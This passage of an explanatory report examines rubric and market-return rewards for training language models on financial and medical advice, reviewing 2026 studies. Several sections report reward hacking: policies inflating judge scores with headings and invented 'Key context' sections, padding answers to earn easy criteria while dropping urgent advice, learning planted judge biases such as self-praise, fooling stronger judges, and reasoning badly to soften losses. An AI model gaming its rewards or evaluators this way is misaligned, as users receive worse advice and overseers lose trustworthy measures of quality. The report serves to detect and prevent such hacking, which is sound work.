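Larger comparisons exist for other financial work. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, had two investment bankers independently apply 2,464 criteria to spreadsheets, presentations and other work by AI agents. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because about two-thirds of the criteria were met. Two people who ticked "met" at random 66.3% of the time would agree on about 55%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes this chance agreement:

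kappa = (0.921 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.82

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. After a senior reviewer settled the bankers' disagreements, Dücker and colleagues compared four automated graders with the final labels. The graders were wrong on 9% to 19% of criteria. They were most accurate at checking whether a particular figure appeared in the work (5% to 12% errors) and much less accurate at tracing a figure across several files (14% to 29%). If a judge of business advice has similar strengths, it will be more reliable at checking whether an answer cites a number than at assessing whether the number is relevant.

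Experts agree less about written answers. Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.59 between experts who graded answers to finance and law questions, and about 0.60 between experts and the two best of three judge models. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which covers financial research reports, gives 0.62 between experts and 0.69 between experts and judge models. *Fund2Persona* (2026) is closer to Intuit's task. In a trial with 15 people, humans and judge models preferred the same piece of personalised financial advice 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

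By these measures, a judge model agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. That is reassuring for a single evaluation, but training requires more of the judge. Experts' disagreements may be scattered, whereas a judge can make the same mistake thousands of times, and the policy will learn to produce whatever triggers it. Krumdick and colleagues found that a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still consistently overrated the models' work. GRPO would cancel out this generosity if it were the same for every answer in a group, but not if it favored a particular style.

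### When every answer gets the same score

The Vanguard researchers also preferred a rubric because a yes-or-no reward often gives every answer in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from that group.

Suppose that each answer to a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a group has G answers. The chance that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the two probabilities add:

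chance of no learning signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and a group of 8, the first term is only 0.00000001. The second is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so about 43% of such groups give no training signal. An easy prompt with p = 0.9 gives the same result, while at p = 0.5 fewer than 1% of groups lack a signal. Doubling the group to 16 answers reduces the share for the hard prompt to about 19%, but doubles the compute needed to generate the answers.

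Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that, under a yes-or-no reward, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Other things being equal, a group with one success in eight moves the policy about two-thirds as far as an evenly split group.

When Bansal and colleagues tested their untrained model with a yes-or-no retrieval reward, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 57% in the worked example. On most prompts, then, the model must have succeeded nearly always or nearly never. In a separate measurement, every attempt failed in 18% of groups. If the two measurements describe similar groups, then every attempt succeeded in about three-quarters of groups, and most of the groups that gave no training signal came from easy questions.

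A graded reward can distinguish between answers that a yes-or-no reward treats as equal. If both of the IRA queries fail to find the right document, a yes-or-no reward gives each of them 0, while the rubric gives one 1 and the other 0.325. The Vanguard team combined its rubric with a graded retrieval score:

reward = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The retrieval score is higher when documents containing the answer rank near the top of the results, and lower when the rewrite loses words from the question or is badly formed. The researchers tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a. With the retrieval score alone, 41.4% of groups contained a difference in reward, and adding the rubric raised this to about 44%. So most of the extra signal came from grading the retrieval, and more than half of the groups still had no difference in reward. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of search agents,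 found a larger contribution from a rubric, which created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups where every attempt had the same outcome.

A rubric's signal can also weaken during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that when all the answers in a group get the same rubric score, it is almost always because they all meet every criterion. Intuit's model was approaching that point with a score of 9.5 out of 10. If all 12 recommendations for a business meet all ten criteria, only the length penalty can separate their scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a few slightly overlong answers would then produce a full-sized update that teaches the model only to be brief.

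### What the Vanguard experiment tested

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each reward and tested it on about 9,000 questions. The table shows how often a document containing the answer appeared in the top three or top ten search results.

| Method | Top three | Top ten | Groups with a learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | 83.3% | – |
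| Rewriting by a prompted model | 67.9% | 80.6% | – |
| Training with a yes-or-no reward | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Training with a graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Training with the retrieval score and rubric (a = 0.85) | 74.0% | 83.9% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6% is the difference between the last row and training with a yes-or-no reward. But the model trained with the yes-or-no reward did worse than searching for the user's original question without rewriting it. Compared with that search, the best model gained 2.1 percentage points in the top three and 0.6 in the top ten. The runs in the headline comparison also differ in more than the reward, because the researchers replaced groups without a signal in the graded runs but not in the yes-or-no run.

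Adding the rubric to the graded retrieval score is a fairer test, and it also gained 2.1 points in the top three. Since the rubric barely increased the number of groups with a signal, the gain probably came from what it rewarded. Another result supports this explanation. Among models trained on the top ten results and tested on the top three, the one without the rubric did 3 points worse than a model trained on the top three, while those with it lost less than half a point. Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric, at about 0.755 out of 1 compared with 0.743. These are single training runs, though, so some of the differences could be luck.

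None of these results measures financial judgment. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public general-knowledge dataset, and the researchers used a general-purpose version of the rubric. The retrieval score, which made up 55% to 85% of the combined reward, depends on the dataset's stored answers to identify useful documents. A firm using this method on questions without stored answers would need to replace most of the reward.

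### Separating real differences from an inconsistent judge

In *RAR^2*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) did train models on professional finance questions, using the finance and law tasks that Akyürek and colleagues had collected. They were concerned that a judge may score the same answer differently each time. When GPT-6 Astra graded 100 fixed answers four times each, the total score changed for 24 of them, compared with 38 under Claude Opus 5 and 60 under DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. With a graded reward, this inconsistency creates score differences within a group of answers, and GRPO trains on them as if they were real differences in quality.

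Their method has the judge apply each criterion five times to each of 16 answers. Suppose that on one criterion, half the answers pass all five times and the others fail all five. The difference is clearly real. On another criterion, every answer passes two or three times out of five, so the differences are probably noise. The method estimates how much of the variation in the average verdicts comes from stable differences between answers:

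reliability = Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Here K is the number of verdicts on each answer, and φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. When φ is 0.2, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.56 (1 ÷ 1.8). The method drops a criterion for a prompt if the estimated probability that its reliability is at least 0.5 falls below 0.55. It always keeps the criteria that experts considered critical.

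Compared with using every criterion, this filter raised the scores of the larger of two trained models from 48.2% to 53.4% on the ordinary finance tasks and from 39.0% to 41.2% on the hard ones. Removing criteria at random made the smaller model worse, so having fewer criteria doesn't explain the gain. The judge in these tests was again the one used in training, but Yin and colleagues also had experts compare answers to 100 finance and law questions from the smaller model trained with and without the filter. The experts, who didn't know which version had written which answer, preferred the one trained with the filter 79 times and the one trained without it 18 times. This is better evidence than the rubric scores, because the experts judged overall quality instead of ticking criteria.

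The researchers also report that the filter raised agreement between the training signal and experts from 72–83%, depending on the judge, to above 95%. Filtering can't explain the whole increase, because with the main judge it dropped about 15% of the verdicts, which could remove at most 15 percentage points of disagreement, yet disagreement fell by 24 points. The agreement figures with and without the filter are not directly comparable, because the experts labelled the items separately for each method and could also drop a criterion in the filtered version.

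Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the researchers made the judge choose its most probable wording every time, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 points. A judge that always marked the ribbon advice as relevant and the flour advice as irrelevant would easily pass the filter, and a developer would discover the mistake only by comparing its verdicts with an expert's.

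## Finding out whether a rubric can be satisfied without better judgment

A rubric can reward bad advice either because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves out something that matters, and each problem needs a different fix.

Suppose the bakery's rubric asks for a saving worked out from the accounts. If an answer says only that savings "could be substantial" and the judge marks the criterion as met, a better judge would fix the problem. But suppose another answer correctly works out the saving on ribbon, adds nine more small savings, and never mentions flour. One sentence about flour would have helped the owner more, but the judge's marks are all correct and a better judge would give the same ones, so the designer has to change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest version of this fault, in which a rubric omits an essential criterion and an answer can ignore that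 requirement without losing reward.

### When the judge credits what isn't there

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Scale AI that separate the two faults. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions that each came with a weighted checklist. A single judge supplied the reward in each run, either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same checklists to the same answers, for evaluation only. Any gap between the two scores therefore comes from the judging. The panel's models come from three companies, but one of them, OpenAI, also made both training judges.

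Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge newly credited. They then measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

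By the end of the medical run, the weak judge awarded about two of every three new points for things that no panel member could find in the answer. The training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge just as the small model did.

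The 53,447 wrong credits were of three kinds, each about equally common. A judge gave full credit when the answer met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a statement that wasn't in the answer, or accepted a point that was on the right topic but wasn't the specific one required. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. Splitting two-part criteria should prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

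The stronger judge's results are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be ordinary disagreement in which the panel is no more likely to be right than the judge. This explanation fits the weak judge less well, because that judge agreed with the experts less often and its disagreement with the panel grew during training.

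Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tried a check that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software then computes the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, it closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy that rubric.

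### A judge that preferred headings

A judge can misgrade answers even when it is given the correct ones. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in one of 16 training runs. In that run, GPT-4o compared the answers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with stored answers to general-knowledge questions, much as a judge did in *Fin-R1*. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The model had started adding headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections to its answers.

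Su searched the model's answers to 150 of these questions for the stored answer or its main words. The judge marked 31.3% of these answers correct, and the post doesn't explain why that is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Only 6.7% of all the answers matched the stored answer, and about 85% of those marked correct did not. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table shows it is a share of all answers.) Word matching can miss a right answer phrased differently, but it counted 8.0% of the untrained model's answers as correct, slightly more than the judge's 5.3%, so it doesn't seem to have been unusually strict.

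Running the judge five times on the same answers gave scores between 32% and 34%, so a consistency test would not have revealed a problem. A formatting test would have, because judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3% when Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. Some of that rise could come from corrections GPT-4o made, since Su doesn't report searching the rewritten answers for the stored ones. Even so, a developer could easily run this test before training.

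Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and hasn't seen the problem again. But the problem appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, and Su now uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a new exploit would look like progress.

A second judge gives some protection against a model that satisfies the rubric without better judgment. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the scores of the training judge and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A gap that grows during training is the warning sign, because the gap would stay the same if one judge just scored higher by a fixed amount. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found that some policies learned to fool the stronger judge as well, so a high score from it doesn't prove quality.

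### When the criteria are met and the answer is worse

To look for the second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to answers from the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long.

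The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric. They also told the panel, when judging without the rubric, to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it will have widened the gap between the two verdicts.

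*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the reward adds up the criteria. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward, and then scored in two ways on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

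Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. When the training was repeated, most of the decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced these scores. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 among physicians themselves. The fall was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the training judge's own family. Because scores fell with all three judges, there is good evidence that the answers became less appropriate. The evidence for how much is much weaker, since the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge.

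### Why easy criteria can pay for a missed decision

One of the study's training rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury is worth 7. An answer that repeats what the user said about the accident and describes whiplash as a common injury, but leaves out the warning signs, therefore gains 15 points and misses the 10 for warning signs.

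In a weighted sum, the points for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, but the model can very easily add a sentence about whiplash. Training that raises the expected reward will therefore tend to teach the model to earn the easy points.

The study's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. The car accident rubric becomes four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Suppose an answer misses only one criterion for recognising an emergency, worth 10 points. It loses 10 of 233 points (4%) if the criteria are summed individually, but all 59 (25%) if they are grouped.

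Grouping also changes which improvement raises the reward most. Suppose three criteria are worth 10 points each out of 100, and the model meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. For simplicity, these chances are independent.

| Improvement | Gain in expected reward, sum | Gain in expected reward, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Meet an easy criterion 100% of the time instead of 90% | 0.01 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0027 |
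| Meet the hard criterion 20% of the time instead of 10% | 0.01 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0243 |

The sum makes the two improvements equally valuable, so the model will make whichever is easier. Grouping makes the improvement on the hard criterion worth nine times as much as the other.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer. For example, an answer gets no credit for the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge gives one verdict for each group.

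### How much grouping recovered

The study trained the same model with many versions of the reward. These are the main results, averaged over three runs for each trained version:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
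| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and grouping the original wording recovered 8.9. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on weights to fix the ribbon problem. A higher weight can put two particular answers in the right order, but the policy can still earn the easy points.

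Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group. The evidence is therefore against scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results, but it doesn't show that the all-or-nothing rule is the best replacement. When every criterion was put into a single group, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, and such ties give GRPO no training signal.

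Even with ProRubric, the model's answers were much less appropriate after training than before. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise it, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The KL penalty preserved much of the appropriateness but removed about half of the gain in coverage. With a plain sum, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness left the model close to its untrained state.

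Training the model to imitate sample answers worked better on these two measures than any of the rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but accuracy on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. A developer who has good sample answers should try imitation before assuming that the task needs a reward.

### Testing a rubric without training a model

A designer can find some of these incentives before spending anything on training, by making known changes to answers and watching the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The procedure is:

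1. Collect answers from the untrained model and score them with the rubric and judge planned for training.
2. Make one change at a time to a copy of each answer. Include changes that make it worse, such as deleting the key advice, and changes that add only the appearance of substance, such as naming an item without analysing it.
3. Paraphrase each answer without changing its meaning, to see how much the score moves when nothing important has changed.
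4. Score the edited copies and average the change for each type of edit.
5. Compare each average with the paraphrase's. If a harmful edit costs no more than a paraphrase, or an empty addition gains much more than one, the reward needs work.

The table gives the average changes on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
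| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under a weighted sum, removing an answer's key advice and adding an empty mention of some item raises its score by about six points. The policy later learned this kind of behaviour. Grouping removed the credit for the empty mention, and the failure clauses penalised the needless test.

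Deleting the key advice didn't lower any of the three rewards much, not even the grouped ones designed to protect it. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers were already weak. If an answer has already failed a group, deleting something else from that group can't lower the score. Running the test on strong answers too, perhaps written by experts, would show whether the reward protects good advice once a model has learned to give it.

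The following example applies the test to financial advice. The bakery's monthly flour bill has risen by $1,200, and the starting answer is the earlier advice to get quotes from rival mills, which scores 0.8 under Intuit's rubric. The changes in the table come from reading the rubric, not from running a judge.

| Edit | Effect on the advice | Expected change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | None | 0 |
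| Promise a saving of $14,400 a year, as if a rival mill would charge the old price | Worse, because nothing in the records supports that price | +0.2 |
| Replace "get quotes from rival mills" with "look for ways to cut flour costs" | Worse, because the owner no longer knows what to do | −0.1 |
| Delete the warning that cheaper flour may bake differently | Slightly worse | −0.1 |
| Move the advice from flour to ribbon | Much worse | −0.1 |

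The promised saving meets the two criteria that the original answer failed. An answer with both the promise and the vague advice would score 0.9, higher than the original. The reward also penalizes the move to ribbon no more than a missing warning. A designer who saw these numbers might put the action, the target and the estimate in one group, with a failure clause for estimates that assume an unsupported price.

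In a real test, a financial expert should confirm that each edit has the intended effect on the advice. The number of answers also limits how small an effect the test can detect. The medical test used 300 answers and found a gain of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. If financial scores vary about as much, 50 answers would give an interval of about plus or minus 3.4 points. That is enough to detect a large reward for empty mentions, but not to tell whether deleting the advice lowers the score by one point or not at all.

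Edits test only the tricks that the designer thinks of. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead used questions that the evidence could not settle, and had a strong model read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. Rubrics written by language models often scored an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one, although the measured rate depended heavily on how the researchers checked the answers.

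### Planting a known bias in the judge

How soon a policy finds a flaw is hard to study in ordinary training, because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical advice.

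The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Self-praise took the longest, at steps 460 and 478. Early in training, the odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so the ordinary score discouraged it. The features that the policy learned to exploit by step 116 were about equally common in good and poor answers. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a policy will quickly exploit any bias that doesn't conflict with the rest of the reward.

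Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Training with the bonus for self-praise also lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

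The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking by comparing answers from early and late in training. It found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. Because these results cover only runs in which hacking occurred, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A developer can make a similar comparison by hand, reading high-scoring answers from several points in training side by side.

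### Whether the evidence carries over to finance

These experiments used questions about medicine, science and general knowledge, ordinary dialogue, and instruction-following tasks. None of them trained a model to give financial advice, and their results differed across fields. In a separate comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The effect of training with a financial rubric could fall anywhere in that range.

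There is reason to expect that a model can score better on Intuit's rubric without better judgment. The reward adds up ten separate criteria, and at least four can each be met by adding a phrase: a number, a name, a risk or an estimate. Numbers and names probably appear at least as often in good advice as in bad, and the policy in CHERRL quickly exploited features like that. Scoring well on the rubric is also evidently different from choosing good actions, since the untrained model in the study by Ben Shoham and colleagues came last on the rubric but second in an estimate based on business records, ahead of all the commercial models.

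Other features of the Intuit study make a collapse like the medical one less likely. The model gives a single recommendation, so it has less room to add unrequested advice. Unsafe advice scores zero however well it meets the other criteria, and the reward penalises long reasoning. The trained model also came first on both the rubric scores and the estimate from business records, which would be surprising if it had learned only to get higher scores from the judge.

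## Using market returns as the reward

A market return is easy to check and hard to fake. Headings, bullet points and invented context can inflate a judge model's score, but they don't affect a share price. However, the return reflects everything that happened to the stock, and the model's reasoning usually accounts for very little of that.

### Luck and skill in a single return

In the earlier example, an edge of half a percentage point took about 576 picks to tell from luck, and a smaller edge takes far longer. Suppose a stock picker's true edge over the index is 0.2% per trade, with a standard deviation of 5%. After n independent trades, the standard error of her average result is 5% ÷ √n. The edge is two standard errors above zero when

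2 × 5 ÷ √n = 0.2, so √n = 50 and n = 2,500

If she makes ten-day trades one after another, about 25 a year, this takes a century. Even then, half of investors with exactly her skill would have a measured edge less than two standard errors above zero.

GRPO scores each answer on the result of one trade. Suppose one answer to a prompt has an expected return 0.2 points higher than another's, and the difference between their actual returns has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The better answer then earns the higher return only 51% of the time, and the update reinforces the worse reasoning the other 49%.

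Answers scored on historical returns often share the same luck, so a slight push in the right direction won't reliably add up, even over many thousands of answers. If a stock jumped by 20% in one fortnight, every answer that names it for that fortnight earns the same 20%, whatever reason it gives. Sampling more answers adds no new returns, and a year of trading contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. The easiest way for the model to raise its reward may be to learn which stocks went up.

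Subtracting the index's return removes little luck that GRPO wouldn't remove anyway. All the answers in a group concern the same day, so they share the same index return, which cancels out when the group's average is subtracted. Neither subtraction corrects for how sensitive each stock is to the market. A stock that usually moves 1.5 times as far as the index will gain about 15% when the index gains 10%, an excess return of five percentage points that requires no skill. In a rising market, a policy can earn excess returns just by favoring such stocks.

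### How Trade-R1 checks the reasoning

In January 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed keeping the return as the reward but adjusting it by how well the reasoning supports the trade. For each trading day, they gave Qwen3-8B about 30,000 tokens of news, price data and interviews, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies with new managers. The model explained its reasoning and picked up to five stocks. They weighted the picks by company size, computed their return over the next ten trading days, and subtracted the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and 0.3% for trading costs.

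To score the reasoning, the software finds the passages that mention each chosen stock and keeps the most relevant ones, which reduces the text to about 10,000 tokens. A judge model, Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Factuality: whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- Deduction: whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- Consistency: whether the evidence supports the decision.

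The reasoning score, s, is the average of the judge's scores for factuality, deduction and consistency. Suppose the model's reason for recommending a drug maker is that regulators have approved its new treatment, but the article says only that a trial has begun. The judge might give 0.2 for factuality, 0.9 for deduction and 0.4 for consistency, so s is 0.5.

In the Chinese test, the trained model returned 37.8% when the judge received the shortened evidence, but only 26.5% when the judge received the full 30,000 tokens. The model returned 32.6% without training.

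None of the three scores measures whether the decision follows the instructions. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model had to find troubled companies with new managers and falling debt. The model acknowledged several times in its reasoning that the news contained nothing about new managers or debt at any of the companies. It recommended five stocks anyway, mostly because the companies had beaten earnings forecasts. An answer like this can score well on all three even though it ignores the investor's request, because the earnings figures are real and good earnings are a reason to buy.

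### Combining the return with the reasoning score

Sun and colleagues tested two ways of combining the return, r, with the reasoning score:

additive reward = r + 2s

asymmetric reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

The additive version makes sense if r is in percentage points. Improving the reasoning score from 0.4 to 0.9 then adds 1 to the reward, the same as one extra percentage point of return, whether the trade gained or lost.

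The asymmetric version is easier to understand once you see how plain multiplication, r × s, goes wrong when a trade loses money. The table compares careful reasoning (s = 0.9) with careless reasoning (s = 0.2).

| Return | Reasoning score | Plain multiplication | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| +4% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| −4% | 0.9 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| −4% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −7.2 |

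Under plain multiplication, careless reasoning shrinks the loss, so the careless answer scores higher. In a group of only these two losing answers, GRPO would give the careless one an advantage of +1 and the careful one −1. The asymmetric reward multiplies a loss by a larger number when the reasoning is worse, so careful reasoning scores higher whether the trade gains or loses.

The model writes its reasoning before the return is known, so its incentive to reason well depends on the average over gains and losses. Under plain multiplication, raising s by 1 raises the expected reward by the average return, which is 0.2 for the stock picker with the small edge. Under the asymmetric reward, the increase is the average size of the move in either direction, which is about 4 if the standard deviation is 5, so the incentive is about twenty times as large.

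Sun and colleagues also tested plain multiplication. With it, the reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. Under the asymmetric reward, the score on losing trades was 0.966. They conclude that the model trained with plain multiplication had learned to reason badly to soften its losses. To do so selectively, it would have needed some sense of which trades would lose. Poor reasoning may also have led to worse trades, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

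As a side effect, the asymmetric reward favours larger gambles when the reasoning is good. When s is 1, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. A well-argued trade that gains or loses 6% with equal probability has an average return of zero, but an average reward of (9 − 6) ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the trade gains or loses 2% instead, the average reward is only 0.5. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this preference, but doesn't remove it from groups that mix gains and losses.

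### What GRPO does to the adjustment

Sun and colleagues argue that the asymmetric reward reduces the influence of luck, because it halves the reward for a profitable trade with groundless reasoning. This holds only if the other answers in the group have better reasoning. Suppose four answers return 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, all with a reasoning score of 0. The formula halves their rewards to 4, 3, 2 and 1. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that is also half as large, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as without the halving, and the luckiest answer is reinforced just as strongly.

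The same cancellation occurs when all the answers are well reasoned and profitable. Under the additive reward, adding the same 2s to every answer's reward also leaves the advantages unchanged. Under the asymmetric formula, a shared reasoning score does change the advantages in a group that mixes gains and losses, because it changes how heavily losses count against gains. But under either formula, answers with the same reasoning score still rank in order of return. As the policy learns to reason well every time, training again reinforces answers according to their returns, although weaker reasoning still lowers an answer's reward.

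The argument also depends on lucky trades having poor reasoning. A carefully argued purchase can profit from a takeover that nobody foresaw, and the formula would then multiply the lucky gain by up to 1.5.

### Trade-R1's results

The researchers trained on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025. They trained each version five times, and the table gives the averages.

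| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Additive reward | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.758 | 0.092 |
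| Asymmetric reward | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.777 | 0.080 |

Training on returns alone cut the reasoning score in China from 0.897 to 0.437 and raised the rate of hallucinations, or invented claims, from 0.019 to 0.225. The return rose by five points over the same training, even though the model's explanations became much less connected to the news.

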